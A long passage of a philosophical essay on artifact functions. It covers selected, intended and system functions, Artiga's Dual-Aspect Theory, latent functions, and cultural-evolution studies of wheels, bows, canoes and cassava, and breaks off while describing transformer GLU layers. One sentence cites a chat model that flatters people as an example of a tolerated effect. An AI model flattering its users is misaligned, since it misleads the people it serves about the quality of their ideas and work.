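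A new variant can arise in any way, as long as people then value the result and reproduce it. Eaton mentions that Teflon came out of a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and that Frank Epperson discovered the popsicle by leaving a fruit drink with a stick in it outside on a freezing night. Success, in Eaton's sense, means doing something that members of a society value, even if the maker didn't intend it.

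Tools do not reproduce themselves, so something else must connect one generation to the next. Beth Preston, who also recognises functions based on an item's present role, gave a well-known account in the 1990s, in which an artifact's proper function is the effect that explains why people reproduced earlier artifacts of its type. For example, a factory makes corkscrews from drawings and moulds, and it keeps making them because earlier ones sold, which they did because they pulled corks. Artiga gives projectile points as another likely case, since people seem to have kept making them because they killed animals.

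People's intentions are part of this process, but those intentions don't have to match the function. A company can reproduce a product because it sells, without knowing which of its effects made people buy it. Products in the same market compete for buyers, so they meet Garson's requirement of interaction more easily than rocks do.

### The first of its kind

Gideon Sundback's first zipper is a hard case for any theory based on copying, and selection theorists have answered it in different ways.

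Eaton replies that inventions are less new than they seem. Thomas Edison gets the credit for inventing the phonograph in 1877, but some twenty years earlier a Frenchman had built a machine that recorded sound, though it couldn't play it back. A few months before Edison's patent, another Frenchman, Charles Cros, had described a way to do both but hadn't built a machine. Later manufacturers moved from cylinders to discs, and tried hard rubber, shellac and celluloid before settling on vinyl. But these forerunners don't solve the problem, because Edison's machine was still the first to play back a recording, so it wasn't a copy of an earlier machine that had done so.

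Millikan's second condition provides a better reply. She argues that a conscious intention has its own proper function, which is to bring about what is intended. Sundback's intention to make something that joins cloth therefore had the function of producing such a thing, and it produced the zipper. This gave the zipper a derived proper function of joining cloth, which it would have had even if it had jammed every time.

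This reply gives the right result, but it makes the designer's intention the immediate source of the function. Selection only explains how intentions came to have functions. The reply also doesn't help with features the designer did not intend. These must either get a function from something else or have none until people copy or keep them because of their effects. It seems right to say that an unnoticed side effect has no function yet, although this is awkward to say of a new zipper.

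### Phantom functions

Preston later concluded that phantom functions refute the theory she had helped to develop. For example, people reproduce feng shui mirrors to deflect qi, a supposed form of energy, but no mirror has ever deflected any.

Glenn Parsons has argued that the theory can account for these cases. One way is to look for effects that the mirrors really have. They may reassure their owners or make a home feel properly arranged, and people may keep buying them because of this. Reassurance would then be the selected function, and deflecting qi would be only what people believe the mirrors do. But this contradicts what the owners would say. It also gives odd results for bug zappers that don't reduce the number of mosquitoes, since their selected function might be making a convincing noise.

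Preston's own solution gave more weight to use. Under her later criterion, an artifact can have a proper function that it never performs if its supposed effect helps explain how people have used such artifacts, and if that use has led people to reproduce them. Deflecting qi meets this criterion because people hang the mirrors where they think qi needs deflecting.

In *The Problem of Phantom Functions* (2017), Sune Holm argues that Preston's criterion can't support two defining features of proper functions: that a thing exists for a purpose, and that there is a standard it can fail to meet. He also argues that the criterion conflicts with her account of how copies of new prototypes acquire functions, and he defends an understanding of phantom functions found in her earlier work.

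Holm's first criticism is a serious one for a selection theorist. An ordinary mirror that doesn't reflect fails to do what earlier mirrors did. But no feng shui mirror has ever deflected qi, so one that doesn't does as well as its predecessors, and fails only by the standard of what its users expect. It seems better to say that deflecting qi is the mirror's intended function, and that its selected function, if it has one, is some effect it actually produces.

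### Copying without rivals

Selection normally means that some variants do better than others, but Dan Sperber and Artiga point out that people often copy an artifact that has no competing variants. A potter may make the only kind of cooking pot anyone in the village knows, because it holds water, without ever having considered another shape. The pot still seems to be for holding water, even though it wasn't selected over an alternative.

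Preston makes a related criticism in *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*. She argues that selection does not pick out proper functions correctly, and that biological fitness has no counterpart in culture. In her view, philosophers should study how people reproduce and use things. Artiga's own theory likewise requires that people have reproduced a type of artifact partly because of its effect, and does not require that it have beaten any rivals. (He also requires an intention.)

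A selection theorist could insist that there are always rivals, such as cracked pots that nobody copies, or the option of making no pot. Counting cracked pots as rivals is reasonable where they exist. But counting the option of making no pot leaves the theory almost empty, because any reason for making something would then count as selection.

It is better to concede the point. Millikan's first condition covers the potter, since it requires copying because of past performance but does not require rivals. It still excludes Boorse's leak, which is not a copy. Garson requires competition or some other interaction because he allows functions for things that merely persist. That requirement is less necessary where people copy something because of what it does.

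Comparing an artifact with its rivals can provide evidence of why people copied it. If a village makes two kinds of pot and people stop copying the one that leaks, this supports the claim that they copied the other because it held water. With only one kind of pot, it is harder to tell whether people copied it because it held water, because it was easy to make or because their parents had made it.

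### Why selection and intention do not simply add up

Each theory explains cases that are difficult for the other, so one could accept both and say that some artifacts have their functions because of selection and others because of intention.

Longy (2007) argues in *Artifacts and Organisms* against combining selected and intended functions in one theory. She holds that a selected function is an objective property of an organ or artifact, while a function that consists in what somebody intends is not objective in the same way. A combined theory would therefore use one word for two quite different kinds of fact. But Longy also thinks that neither selection nor intention alone can account for all artifact functions. She concludes that philosophers need a new theory, still based on a thing's history, that applies equally to organisms and artifacts. Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations*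 attempts a single definition of this sort by supplementing the usual account of selection with a clause about contributing to goals.

Longy's argument is strongest against someone who wants to say what *the* function of an artifact is. Someone who treats intended and selected functions separately can accept that they are different kinds of fact, but listing both does not settle which standard to apply. For example, a tissue that removed cold cream perfectly but tore when someone sneezed into it would have served Kimberly-Clark's original purpose while disappointing most of its customers.

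## System function and combined theories

An item's intended function depends on a person's earlier plan, and its selected function depends on a history of copying. Its system function depends only on what it now contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Cummins (1975) gave this approach its standard form in *Functional Analysis*. He argued that scientists describe a thing's function to explain how the system containing it works, whereas the philosophers he opposed assumed that scientists do so to explain why the thing is there.

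### Explaining how a system works

Cummins uses the example of an assembly line, which can produce radios because each worker or machine on it can do a simpler task and they do these tasks in a certain order. A worker can also whistle and lift heavy boxes, but her function on the line is the task that helps explain how the line makes radios. If the line also makes clocks, she may have a different function in making those.

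His definition generalises this. The function of *x* in a system *s* is to φ, relative to an analytical account *A* of *s*'s capacity to ψ, if and only if:

- *x* is capable of φ-ing in *s*; and
- *A* appropriately and adequately accounts for *s*'s capacity to ψ, in part by appealing to *x*'s capacity to φ in *s*.

For example, the circulatory system can transport food and oxygen around the body, and an account of how it does so includes the heart's capacity to pump. Relative to that account, the heart's function is to pump. People can leave the account unstated because they all have the same one in mind. A function's dependence on an account is easier to see in cooking, where stirring may keep the mixture from sticking in one recipe and do something else in another.

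The definition could easily become trivial. The circulatory system also makes a throbbing noise at various speeds, and the heart's beating explains the throb. Cummins accepts this explanation but denies that it supports calling noise-making the heart's function. He says an analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind from it, and that the parts are organised in a complex way. Explaining a noise by smaller noises meets all three criteria poorly. He admits that how interesting an analysis is remains a matter of degree, which he calls "philosophically disappointing".

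Cummins also argues that a function can't explain why an organism has a particular part. In fresh water, many single-celled organisms use a structure called the contractile vacuole to expel excess water. Marine species have one too, although they have the opposite problem. He concludes that an organism has a vacuole because its genes specify one, and would have it whatever the vacuole did. This is right about a single organism. But selection theorists want to know why organisms with such genes are common, which is a different question, and Cummins concedes that functions can help to explain why a genetic plan has not died out.

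Cummins makes an exception for artifacts because people put their parts there for reasons. The upright piece of a sundial is there because someone believed its shadow would show the time. But suppose the "sundial" is a piece of stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. Cummins allows that telling the time is now the stone's function, though this doesn't explain how the stone got there.

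### A loose nut and a seized pump

Larry Wright had already described a case that causes trouble for this approach. A small nut works loose inside an engine and happens to fall under the screw that adjusts a valve, where it corrects the valve's bad adjustment. The engine now runs smoothly partly because of the nut, but Wright thought nobody would call adjusting the valve the nut's function.

On Cummins's definition, holding up the screw is the nut's function, relative to an account of how this engine runs smoothly. His restrictions on trivial analyses don't exclude it, because an engine has a complex organisation and holding up a screw is much simpler than running smoothly. A defender could accept this result, because a mechanic does need to know what the nut does. If she removes it without knowing, the engine will run badly. But this reply gives up the ordinary distinction between function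 and accident.

Dong and Piccinini similarly object, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, that an account based on causal roles has to count both transmitting signals and producing heat as functions of nerve cells. This is a little unfair to Cummins, who would count producing heat as a function only relative to an explanation that needs it, perhaps of how the body stays warm. But he still has no reason to say that transmitting signals is what nerve cells are really for.

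Malfunction is a more serious difficulty because the first clause of the definition requires an item to be capable of performing its function. A seized pump can't pump, so under this definition pumping isn't its function and the pump isn't malfunctioning. In a footnote, Cummins allows people to say that a device is for preventing accidents even if it can't prevent them, provided they mean that someone intended it to. He sets this use aside because the things scientists most need to analyse often have no designer, or might really do something other than what people intended. His examples of the latter are social institutions and complex computers.

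Brandon Conley proposed a repair in 2023. As Dong and Piccinini describe it, an item malfunctions if it fails to play the role that similar items play in similar systems. The seized pump malfunctions because other pumps of its kind pump. If the nut slipped out, it would not be malfunctioning, because other nuts of its kind don't adjust valves.

This helps, but it requires a way of deciding which items are similar. Physically, a seized pump may be most like other seized pumps. If the relevant class is "things that are supposed to pump", the solution assumes what it was meant to explain. According to *An Alternative to Conceptual Analysis*, Millikan and Neander argue that only proper function can place items in categories such as "heart". Manufactured goods are easier to classify, since a class can consist of everything a factory made from the same drawings. Organs and one-of-a-kind artifacts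 are harder.

### Preston's two kinds of function

In *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* (1998), Beth Preston concluded that both approaches are right about something, and she recognised two separate kinds of function for organisms as well as artifacts. A thing's proper function comes from the history that led to its reproduction, while its system function is what it contributes now. A screwdriver being used to open a paint can has the proper function of driving screws and, for the moment, the system function of prising up the lid. The loose nut has adjustment as a system function but not as a proper function, and the seized pump has a proper function that it can't perform.

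Artiga objects that this multiplies functions, since a hammer in use would have two functions with the same content, driving nails. This doesn't seem a serious problem, because one function explains why shops sell hammers and the other explains how a particular carpenter is getting a nail into the wall. A bigger problem is that an amulet against the evil eye gets neither kind of function, since no amulet has ever protected anyone from the evil eye.

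Preston also criticised Millikan's derived proper functions, such as the one the first zipper gets from its inventor's intention. If an intention can confer a proper function, every passing intention might do so. Opening a can would then be a proper function of a screwdriver that someone meant to use for it, and Preston's distinction between proper function and system function would disappear.

Millikan replied to Preston in 1999 with *Wings, Spoons, Pills, and Quills*, which has the same subtitle as Preston's paper, "A Pluralist Theory of Function". In *Biofunctions*, which draws partly on that reply, Millikan treats Cummins's sense of "function" as different from her own but equally legitimate. Her remaining disagreement with Preston is therefore about new artifacts. For Millikan, the first zipper had a proper function from the start, whereas on Preston's division it had at most a system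 function, and only if it worked. Artiga holds that an intended use can give an object a function, and he contrasts this view with Millikan's. If her theory counts only the intentions people have when making things, it can give the zipper a proper function without giving one to every improvised tool.

An artifact can also have several functions of the same kind. Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson hold that an artifact has at most one proper function at a time, which comes from its recent success in the marketplace. Wittingslow, in *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty*, replies that their own definition gives high-heeled shoes two proper functions. People in early modern France bought these shoes partly to keep their feet out of the filth in the street, and partly because the shoes became a sign of rank at the court of Louis XIV. These functions conflict, because shoes that were hard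 to walk in signalled rank by showing that a courtier had other people to walk for him. A history of selection can therefore set more than one standard for the same object.

### The exchange of 2003

In 2003 Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes, who went on to develop the ICE theory, proposed four requirements for a theory of artifact function:

1. It should distinguish an artifact's proper functions from accidental or temporary ones.
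2. It should allow for malfunction.
3. It should require some support for ascribing a function, even to a broken item.
4. It should give new kinds of artifact the right functions.

They argued that theories based on reproduction without intention fail the fourth requirement. They also argued that only a theory based on intention could satisfy all four, and they proposed one.

Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, replied that intention theories, including theirs, fail the first requirement. Under these theories, Neander's shoe gets the function of hammering as soon as someone uses it on a nail. Preston suspected that the list of requirements was inconsistent and recommended dropping the fourth to preserve the social side of function. People generally experience a fork as being for eating, whatever the person holding it intends.

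Houkes and Vermaas later relied on institutionalised use plans, which do separate walking from hammering, but only by appealing to what society recognises. That seems to concede much of Preston's point. Her own solution has a problem too, because it leaves the inventor of a zipper that jams with no grounds for calling it defective. The requirements look inconsistent mainly if one kind of function has to meet them all. We can keep both verdicts by attributing an intended function to the prototype and a selected function to the fork.

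### Contributions to goals

Another way to exclude the loose nut is to restrict which capacities count. Dong and Piccinini defend a goal-contribution account, on which a biological function is a regular contribution by a type of trait to one of an organism's goals. The goals are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. An organism doesn't need to be thinking of these goals, because they are objective conditions for a population's continued existence. Nerve signals contribute to survival, for example, while the heat from nerve cells is usually a by-product.

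The contribution also has to be regular. Suppose a man with a headache goes out to buy painkillers, and a bomb destroys his office while he is at the pharmacy. The headache saved his life, but headaches don't have the function of protecting people from bombs. A trait malfunctions if it fails to perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Digestion can slow down during hard exercise without malfunctioning, because the muscles need the blood.

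Dong and Piccinini think their account handles new traits and artifacts better than selection theories do. A mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar helps the bacterium immediately, but a selection theorist must deny that the mutation has a function until selection has favoured it. The same goes for a newly invented gadget.

Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable*, doubt that the account has this advantage, because it requires regular contributions and a new trait has not yet made any. They also object that if pneumonia spread to almost everyone, most lungs would work badly, and lungs would no longer make their contribution regularly. On the goal-contribution account, they would then lose their function, and so would no longer be malfunctioning. Healthy organs could lose their function too. Eyes may convert light into signals perfectly well but contribute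 nothing to survival because another part of the body has failed.

The most difficult case that Hundertmark and colleagues raise for Dong and Piccinini concerns how regularly a trait must make a contribution for it to count as a function. At most one sperm cell in about 300 million fertilises an egg, yet fertilising eggs is the function of sperm. Heart sounds contribute to survival far more often, by helping doctors to diagnose illness, but diagnosis is not their function. No single threshold gives the right answer in both cases. Hundertmark and colleagues propose selection as the measure, because rare success was enough for selection to favour sperm, but selection did not favour hearts for making sounds that doctors could hear.

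Only this last argument requires selection. As Hundertmark and colleagues themselves say, the problems about widespread disease disappear if past contributions count as well as present ones. A theory could include past contributions without mentioning selection. It would still need a way to decide how regular a contribution has to be, and selection provides a principled one.

The dispute rests on whether an effect is a function because selection favoured it, or whether selection could favour it because it was already a function. Both sides can accept that the mutation helps the first bacterium, that its descendants multiply as a result, and that the trait eventually becomes common because of what it does. They disagree only about when to start calling digestion of the sugar a function. It is clearer to call it a system function at the beginning and a selected function later, because only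 later does it explain why the trait is common.

Hundertmark and colleagues also suggest a compromise they call a blueprint function. This is the contribution a trait would make to the system's capacities if the whole system were fully functional and in its natural environment. Past selection determines what counts as fully functional and natural, but the individual trait doesn't need its own history of selection.

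Extending this idea to artifacts would solve both of the earlier problems. An engine in proper order has a working pump and no loose nut under the valve screw, so the seized pump would have a blueprint function and the nut would not. The idea would also help determine where a system begins and ends. Eaton observes that the tyres and chain are proper parts of a bicycle while the basket and horn are not, because a bicycle can do what it is supposed to do without them. But this extension would require showing that a machine's design history can play the role that natural selection plays for organisms.

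### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The British management theorist Stafford Beer coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", which people often use to criticise institutions. He meant that results are a better starting point than announced intentions. He thought there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, criticized the slogan in 2025. One of his examples is a hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients. Taken literally, the slogan implies that the hospital's purpose is to cure only two-thirds of them. The obvious explanation is that the staff are trying to cure every patient, but cancer is hard to treat.

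Alexander is right about the literal claim, which confuses a thing's function with its effects. The claim counts even more effects as functions than Cummins's definition, which requires an effect to help explain some capacity of a larger system. It also implies that a system can never fail at its purpose, because whatever the system does becomes its purpose.

The slogan is more reasonable as advice about evidence. If an institution keeps producing an effect that its managers could easily prevent, it makes sense to ask whether that effect helps keep the institution going. Deaths from cancer don't keep the hospital open. But suppose a town keeps a confusing set of parking rules because the fines pay for the parking office. Raising money is then a selected function of the rules, even if the council sincerely says they are meant to reduce traffic.

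### The Dual-Aspect Theory

Artiga wants to combine intention and reproduction without recognising two kinds of function. In the Dual-Aspect Theory, they are two aspects of a single property. An effect F of an item *x* is a paradigm case of artifact function if and only if:

1. *x* belongs to a type X, and people have reproduced items of type X at least partly because those items performed F; and
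2. some agent with control over *x* designs it, produces it or intends to use it for F-ing.

An effect that meets both conditions is a central case of an artifact function. An effect that meets only one is probably still a function, but a marginal one, and an effect that meets neither is not an artifact function. Artiga places four examples at the corners of a graph, which can also be drawn as a table.

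| | People reproduced the type because it does F | People did not reproduce the type because it does F |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone with control intends the item to do F** | Hammer, driving nails: paradigm function | Amulet, protecting the wearer from the evil eye: marginal function |
| **Nobody with control intends the item to do F** | Totem pole, reinforcing cooperation within the group: marginal function | Rock, blocking the wind: no function |

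The table classifies effects, so one object can appear in more than one cell. For example, if people kept making amulets partly because wearers felt safer, but nobody made or wore them for that purpose, reassurance would belong in the same cell as the totem pole's effect on cooperation.

Control is necessary because otherwise anyone could give any object a function just by intending it to have one. Artiga can decide in his living room that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest, but this doesn't give the tower a new function. His notion of control is broad, however, and includes deliberately leaving something alone. If he knows that his neighbour is allergic to some plants in his garden and leaves them uncut in order to annoy the neighbour, that becomes the plants' function. A gardener who merely tolerates the neighbour's sneezing doesn't have this intention. Similarly, a company that knows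 its chat model flatters people and releases it anyway may intend the flattery or merely tolerate it.

The first condition requires reproduction, so an effect that only keeps a thing in existence does not meet it. Boorse described a hornet whose buzzing frightens a farmer out of killing it. The buzzing explains why the hornet is still there, but nobody reproduced hornets because of it. The condition is therefore narrower than Garson's theory, under which a trait can get a function by outlasting others without being copied.

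### Why one-sided functions are marginal

Artiga borrows the contrast between paradigm and marginal cases from Peter Godfrey-Smith's work on evolving populations. Honeybees are a paradigm case, while sponges have only some of the relevant features. Similarly, penguins are birds although they can't fly, and nobody concludes that "bird" has two senses.

He gives different reasons for the two kinds of marginal function. A function that depends on intention alone explains little about the object. We can predict much of an umbrella's shape from its function, but almost nothing about an amulet from its function of protecting against the evil eye. If someone uses a seashell as a horn, that function may explain why they keep it on a shelf, but not why the shell exists or has its form. A merely intended function may also be impossible to perform.

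If an object's function depends on reproduction alone, the people who make and use it may not know its function, though people can normally say what their own tools are for. Artiga adds that making artifacts is primarily intentional, and that reproduction can't give a function to a new type of object.

The case against the amulet is stronger than the case against the totem pole. People's ignorance of a function doesn't make it less important in explaining why the object exists. If communities kept carving totem poles because the poles strengthened cooperation, that effect may explain the practice better than anything the carvers would have said. "Marginal" is therefore best understood as "untypical of artifacts" rather than "weak in effect".

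Both conditions also come in degrees. Designers, producers and users may share an intention or have different ones, and an effect may be the main reason for copying a thing or only a small part of it. Most real cases will therefore fall somewhere between the corners. An effect's position can also change over time. When the first customer used a Kleenex to catch a sneeze, this function was merely intended, like the amulet's. It moved towards the hammer's corner as sales for that use led the company to make more tissues.

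Some philosophers will think the theory still allows too many functions, because it lacks the support requirement that Houkes and Vermaas use to rule out cases like the matchstick spacecraft. Artiga answers with the example of Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy that contains one part duck liver and heart to 10^400 parts water. Scientists who say it doesn't work are assuming that it is for treating illness. He also points out that a badly damaged phone still has a function, even though it may never perform it again. He thinks far-fetched functions are rare simply because people seldom have far-fetched intentions.

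Another objection is that a coin would become a screwdriver whenever someone used it to turn a screw. Artiga replies that function only partly determines what kind of object something is. Psychologists have found that people often classify an object more by its physical features than by its function when the two conflict. Being money is also a more central function of the coin than turning screws, because it meets both conditions.

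A pluralist could still say that the theory recognises two kinds of function under one name, since either condition is enough on its own. Artiga's comparison with birds answers this only in part. The two aspects usually occur together because people tend to copy things that work and use the copies for the same purpose. But when they occur separately, calling both results marginal doesn't settle which standard applies.

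## Features that persist though nobody knows why they work

People often make things that work without knowing why. Roman builders wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and they made it without knowing about the minerals that strengthened it. They could still intend the concrete's durability, because they knew about it and lacked only an explanation. Intended and selected functions differ when people are wrong about an effect or haven't noticed it, since nobody can intend an effect they don't know about.

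### Unknown mechanisms and unknown effects

Charles Goodyear wanted rubber that would stay firm in the heat and flexible in the cold. Eaton recounts that Goodyear got it when he accidentally spilled a mixture onto a hot stove. He didn't know that sulphur was linking the long molecules in the rubber, because chemists had not yet discovered such molecules. Manufacturers kept making this vulcanised rubber because it held its shape, which is also what Goodyear meant it to do. The definitions of intended and selected function don't include a mechanism, so ignorance of the mechanism can't make the two functions differ.

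A maker can also be mistaken about the effect itself. The Naskapi, a hunting people of Labrador, used to hold a caribou's shoulder blade over hot coals and read the cracks as directions to game. In 1957 the sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore suggested that the ritual might have helped them hunt. Hunters who return to the places where they last succeeded become predictable, and the caribou learn to avoid them. The cracks would have sent the hunters in roughly random directions. If they kept the ritual because it brought in more meat, its selected function was to make their routes unpredictable, although its intended function was to show where the caribou were, which the cracks could not do. Moore had no figures comparing hunts with and without the ritual, so this is only a possibility.

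Sometimes nobody notices a feature's effect. A festival might keep villagers on good terms with one another, even though they hold it only because their parents did.

One way to distinguish these cases is to ask what the people involved would have done if they had known the truth. Learning the chemistry would not have changed Goodyear's reason for making rubber. A hunter who learned that the cracks had nothing to do with caribou might have stopped burning bones. If the villagers learned what the festival did for them, they might start holding it for that purpose, and the effect would then become an intended function too.

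### Manifest and latent functions

The usual name for unnoticed effects, latent functions, comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949). A latent function helps a social system to adjust or adapt, but the participants neither intend nor recognise it. Merton called the function manifest if they do both. His best-known example of a latent function comes from the rain ceremonies of the Hopi in Arizona. The ceremonies don't produce rain, but they bring together the scattered members of a group for a common activity, which may strengthen their sense of belonging. Merton wanted sociologists to look for such consequences instead of dismissing the ceremonies as superstition. The totem pole that strengthens cooperation is a similar case.

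Merton's two terms don't cover every effect. People can recognise an effect without intending it, as when a factory owner knows that her chimney dirties the neighbours' washing. A latent effect in his sense must be both unintended and unrecognised.

The standard objection is that a benefit doesn't explain why a practice exists. Jon Elster, a philosopher and social theorist, set out in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) what such an explanation would need. The function of a practice X for a group Z is Y, and explains X, only if:

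1. Y is an effect of X;
2. Y is beneficial for Z;
3. the people who produce X don't intend Y;
4. the members of Z don't recognise Y, or don't recognise that X causes it;
5. Y maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Elster thought that social scientists often established the benefit but assumed the feedback. For the Hopi, feedback might mean that groups with regular ceremonies stayed together and taught the ceremonies to their children, while groups without them drifted apart. Merton's example doesn't include evidence of this, so we can call a sense of belonging a benefit of the ceremonies and perhaps a system function, but we have no reason to call it their selected function.

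G. A. Cohen had defended a more permissive view in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He argued that we can have good evidence that something exists because of its effects before we know how those effects sustain it. Biologists before Darwin, for example, could reasonably believe that animals had certain organs because those organs were useful. If a practice appears wherever it would be beneficial and disappears wherever it wouldn't, that supports a functional explanation even if nobody has traced the feedback loop. But some loop must still exist, and a single group with one beneficial ceremony doesn't show such a pattern.

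Artiga imposes a similar requirement on artifacts. He sees no obvious reason to call an effect a function if nobody intended it, it happened only once, and it doesn't help explain why people reproduced the object. He adds that the latent functions described in the literature typically do help explain why people maintained an object or practice. The term "latent function" is therefore misleading unless the effect meets Elster's fifth condition.

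### A wheel that improved without better theories

Researchers have tested whether a technology can improve without its makers understanding it any better. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in which students in Lille had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions, so there were 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass was when it started.

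The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and then the next student saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. Part of each student's pay depended on how well the next one did. After finishing, they answered ten questions about which of two wheels, if either, would be faster.

In the first 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel went at about 154, so the fifth students had closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap. Understanding did not improve, with an average score of 4.60 out of 10 at the start and 4.47 at the end. Guessing would have given about 3.3.

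In another 14 chains, each student could also write a short theory for the next student. The wheels improved at a similar rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that mentioned both factors that mattered. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

The experiment doesn't show that reasoning is unnecessary. The students did not try arrangements at random, and many started with sensible ones, so they may have had useful intuitions that the questions didn't measure. The estimated change in understanding is also imprecise. Its 95 per cent interval ran from −0.34 to 0.25 points per generation, so understanding could have risen by about one point over the whole chain. And the wheel is much easier to improve than most technologies because it has four weights,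 a clear goal and an exact score after each run, although Derex and his colleagues point out that its simplicity should also have made it easier to understand.

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex later addressed the main criticism in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*. They note that Derex's earlier work only compared trends in performance and understanding, and didn't test what reasoning contributed. They therefore ran chains under three conditions. Some participants adjusted a digital wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders without knowing that the payoffs came from the wheel. For a third group, the researchers assigned the same payoffs to slider positions at random, so there was nothing to understand.

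The first experiment had 450 participants, and average payoffs rose by 1.2 to 1.6 pence per generation in all three conditions. Among those using sliders, people who could exploit the wheel's hidden structure earned about 11 pence more than those with random payoffs. Part of this lead could have been luck, because beginners tended to put all the sliders at equal distances, and such arrangements happened to pay well on the wheel. Saral and colleagues therefore repeated the study with 450 new participants, unequal weights and the aim of making the wheel as slow as possible without stopping it. The advantage fell to about 4 pence, and people who watched the digital wheel did no better than those who used sliders with the same hidden structure.

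The results suggest that reasoning speeds up improvement, especially early on, but that keeping the better versions can produce some improvement on its own. The chains with random payoffs are the clearest evidence of this, because no theory could have helped those participants.

Even in the wheel experiments, everyone knew what they were trying to achieve and could see how well they had done. They kept an arrangement because it had the effect they wanted. The experiments therefore show selection without understanding of the mechanism, but they give no reason to separate what the wheel was selected for from what its makers intended.

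### Bows and canoes

A bow is harder to improve than a wheel. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* explains that a spear-thrower and a bow both use leverage, but a bow also stores elastic energy in the wood and converts it into motion. Changing one feature can affect several others. Saral and colleagues mention, for example, that adjusting the string to make arrows faster might also increase vibration.

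Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied what bow-makers know about such trade-offs among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. ASU News described the study in *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). The researchers interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect arrow speed or the noise of the shot. For example, they asked whether increasing the brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow, would make the arrow go faster, slower or at the same speed.

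Hadza bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs in bow design but not others. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some design choices seemed to follow custom rather than aim for the best performance. Yet over 95 per cent of Hadza men own a bow, and hunters use bows to get most of the meat in their diet.

*Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* argues, by contrast, that bow hunting requires people to understand that a bent branch stores energy and can propel an arrow. This is compatible with the interviews, because a person can know that bending the wood drives the arrow and still be wrong about brace height. Harris himself thinks the study supports a mixture of causal knowledge and inherited custom.

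The bow as a whole has the same intended and selected function, since the Hadza make bows to kill game and keep making them because they kill game. This may not be true of its individual features. Suppose that a bow-maker copies his father's brace height, believing that it makes no difference to speed, and that hunters abandoned bows with other brace heights because those bows shot badly. The brace height would then have a selected function that no living bow-maker intended. The interviews are consistent with this but don't establish it. A custom can also last because people want to do as their neighbours do, and some customary features may have no effect on the arrow's flight.

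In 1908, the philosopher Émile Chartier, who wrote as Alain, noted that every boat is copied from another boat, and that a badly made one sinks after a voyage or two and so is never copied. In that sense, he wrote, the sea itself shapes the boats by choosing those that work and destroying the others.

Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich tested a similar idea in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (2008). They used published descriptions of Polynesian canoes to record which island groups had each of roughly a hundred functional features, such as ways of attaching an outrigger, and about forty decorative ones. If most changes to a working hull are harmful, selection should remove them, and functional features should differ less between islands than carvings and paint do. They found that the functional features had changed more slowly.

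This is good evidence that performance at sea mattered, but it doesn't show who or what did the selecting. Careful builders who refused to alter a sound hull would have produced the same pattern as the loss of bad canoes at sea. Islanders may also have deliberately changed their decorations to look different from their neighbours, which would widen the gap even without selection at sea. Whichever explanation is right, the builders wanted canoes that stayed afloat, so the sea in Alain's account selects for the same effect that the builders intended, at least for the boat as a whole.

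### Cassava

Cassava processing is a better candidate for an unnoticed effect. Bitter cassava, a South American root crop, releases cyanide when eaten without enough preparation. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make it safe. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the solids for about two more days before baking them.

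Boiling alone removes most of the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, such as vomiting. But it leaves enough cyanide to cause chronic poisoning, which can take years to appear and may damage the nerves. A woman who left out the slower steps would save hours of work, and the food would taste fine. By the time anyone in her family became ill, she would have little reason to blame the change in her cooking. Henrich concludes that learners are safer copying the whole procedure than judging each step.

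He supports this with an example from Africa, where the Portuguese introduced cassava from South America without the Amazonian methods of preparing it. The crop spread quickly, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in some places hundreds of years later.

The same procedure seems to have both an intended and a selected function. The cooks intend it to make the roots edible. If families that skipped steps became ill and had fewer children or imitators, the slower steps also have the selected function of preventing chronic poisoning, which nobody needed to intend.

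The African comparison supports part of this argument by suggesting that the procedure is valuable and hard to reinvent. It doesn't show that the Tukanoans kept it because it protected them from chronic poisoning. They may have kept it largely out of custom and for the starch, flour and drink it also produces, which the cooks can see and enjoy. To meet Elster's fifth condition, Henrich would need evidence that households or communities with the full procedure lasted longer or attracted more imitators because they were healthier. Such an effect is plausible for a poison in a staple food, and considerably more plausible than the corresponding explanation of the Hopi ceremonies, but it is still an inference.

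### Components of neural networks

Machine-learning researchers also use components whose success they can't explain. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) is a famous example. A transformer, the type of network behind most chat models, contains layers that process each piece of text separately. In the standard version, a layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of parameters *W*₁, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second table *W*₂:

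max(0, *xW*₁)*W*₂.

Shazeer tried layers that compute two sets of numbers from the input and multiply them together. In the version called SwiGLU, one set first passes through a smooth curve called Swish:

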